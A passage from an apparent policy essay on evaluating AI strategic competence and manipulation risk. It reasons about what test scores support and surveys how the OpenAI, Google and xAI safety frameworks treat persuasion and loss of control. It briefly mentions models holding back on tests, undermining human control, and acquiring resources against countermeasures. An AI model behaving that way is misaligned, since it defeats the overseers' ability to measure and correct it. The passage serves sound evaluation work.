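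Carlsmith's three properties all concern what a system can do. His argument also requires the system to have objectives that would lead it to seek power in ways people did not intend, and a model's success in planning disputes is not evidence that it has such objectives.

### What a high or low score supports

Suppose that before an exam, a tester thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack strategic competence in planning disputes. If 95% of models with the competence would score at least 0.90, but so would 80% of models without it, a score that high raises the probability of competence only from 50% to 54%, because most models would reach it even without the competence.

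Failing the play test is stronger evidence, but its strength depends on how hard the tester tries to help the model show its competence. Suppose 95% of models without the competence would fail, and so would 40% of those with it, because the harness hampers them. A failure would then lower the probability that a model has the competence from 50% to 30%. If better tools reduced that 40% to 10%, a failure would lower the probability to about 10%.

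Developers acknowledge this in their safety policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a one-time attempt to draw out a model's capabilities as a lower bound on what the model may do in real use. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) notes that others may put far more effort into drawing out capabilities than Google puts into assessing risk.

OpenAI also writes that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a dangerous threshold, although passing them doesn't establish that it has. An exam could rule out strategic competence in this way if the competence required the knowledge being tested and the model did its best. A closed-book exam often doesn't meet the first condition, because a model in a real dispute can look up the rules.

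| Result | What a developer or evaluator may claim |
|---|---|
| High on questions, play not tested | The model can state and apply the rules of these towns |
| Low in play, much higher with the route | With these tools, it often failed to find the procedure but could carry out much of it |
| Low in play even with the route | With these tools, it failed at execution or against these opponents |
| High play in real towns, low in fictional ones | It has strategic competence in familiar institutions of this kind |
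| High play in both, against models only | It can work out how to beat other models under new rules |
| High play in both, against people too | It has strategic competence in institutions of this kind, relative to the people tested |

The score when the model is given the route matters more for misuse, because an experienced lawyer or lobbyist could supply the route and have the model carry it out many times. If the concern is a system acting alone, the relevant score is the one without the route.

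No row supports the claim that a model lacks the ability. To claim that, an evaluator would also need low scores with several harnesses, a serious attempt to improve them, and checks that the model wasn't holding back. Even then, better tools for the same model could make the claim outdated.

### What current safety frameworks cover

Developers assess persuasion more explicitly than strategy. In April 2025, OpenAI moved persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to manage the most serious risks. It planned to handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected.

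In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) returned to the subject, now under the name of harmful manipulation, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework defines graded tiers for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may address such risks better than testing beforehand. This is reasonable for influence operations, where the harm may come from thousands of accounts that no laboratory test would reproduce. But monitoring starts only once people are using the model, and a contest against people could give some warning before then.

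Google does define a level for manipulation, which is also exploratory. A model reaches it if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, enough that it could reasonably be expected to add harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind (2026) describes an experiment that randomly assigned people to a condition without AI or to a conversation with a model, with or without explicit steering. The researchers measured attitudes before and after, then behaviour. They separated ability from inclination by assessing both how well manipulation works (efficacy) and how readily the model attempts it (propensity). xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also assesses harmful manipulation, alongside weapons and cyberattacks.

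None of these three companies' documents has a separate category for winning contests in courts, markets or legislatures. Google's closest category is a level for stealth and situational awareness, which a model reaches when Google can no longer rule out that the model could significantly undermine human control. OpenAI's highest tier for loss of control is closer, since its examples include a model that "can acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures". Someone has to take those countermeasures, so the example describes strategic competence without using the term, but OpenAI attaches no test or score to it. OpenAI also describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. It was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.
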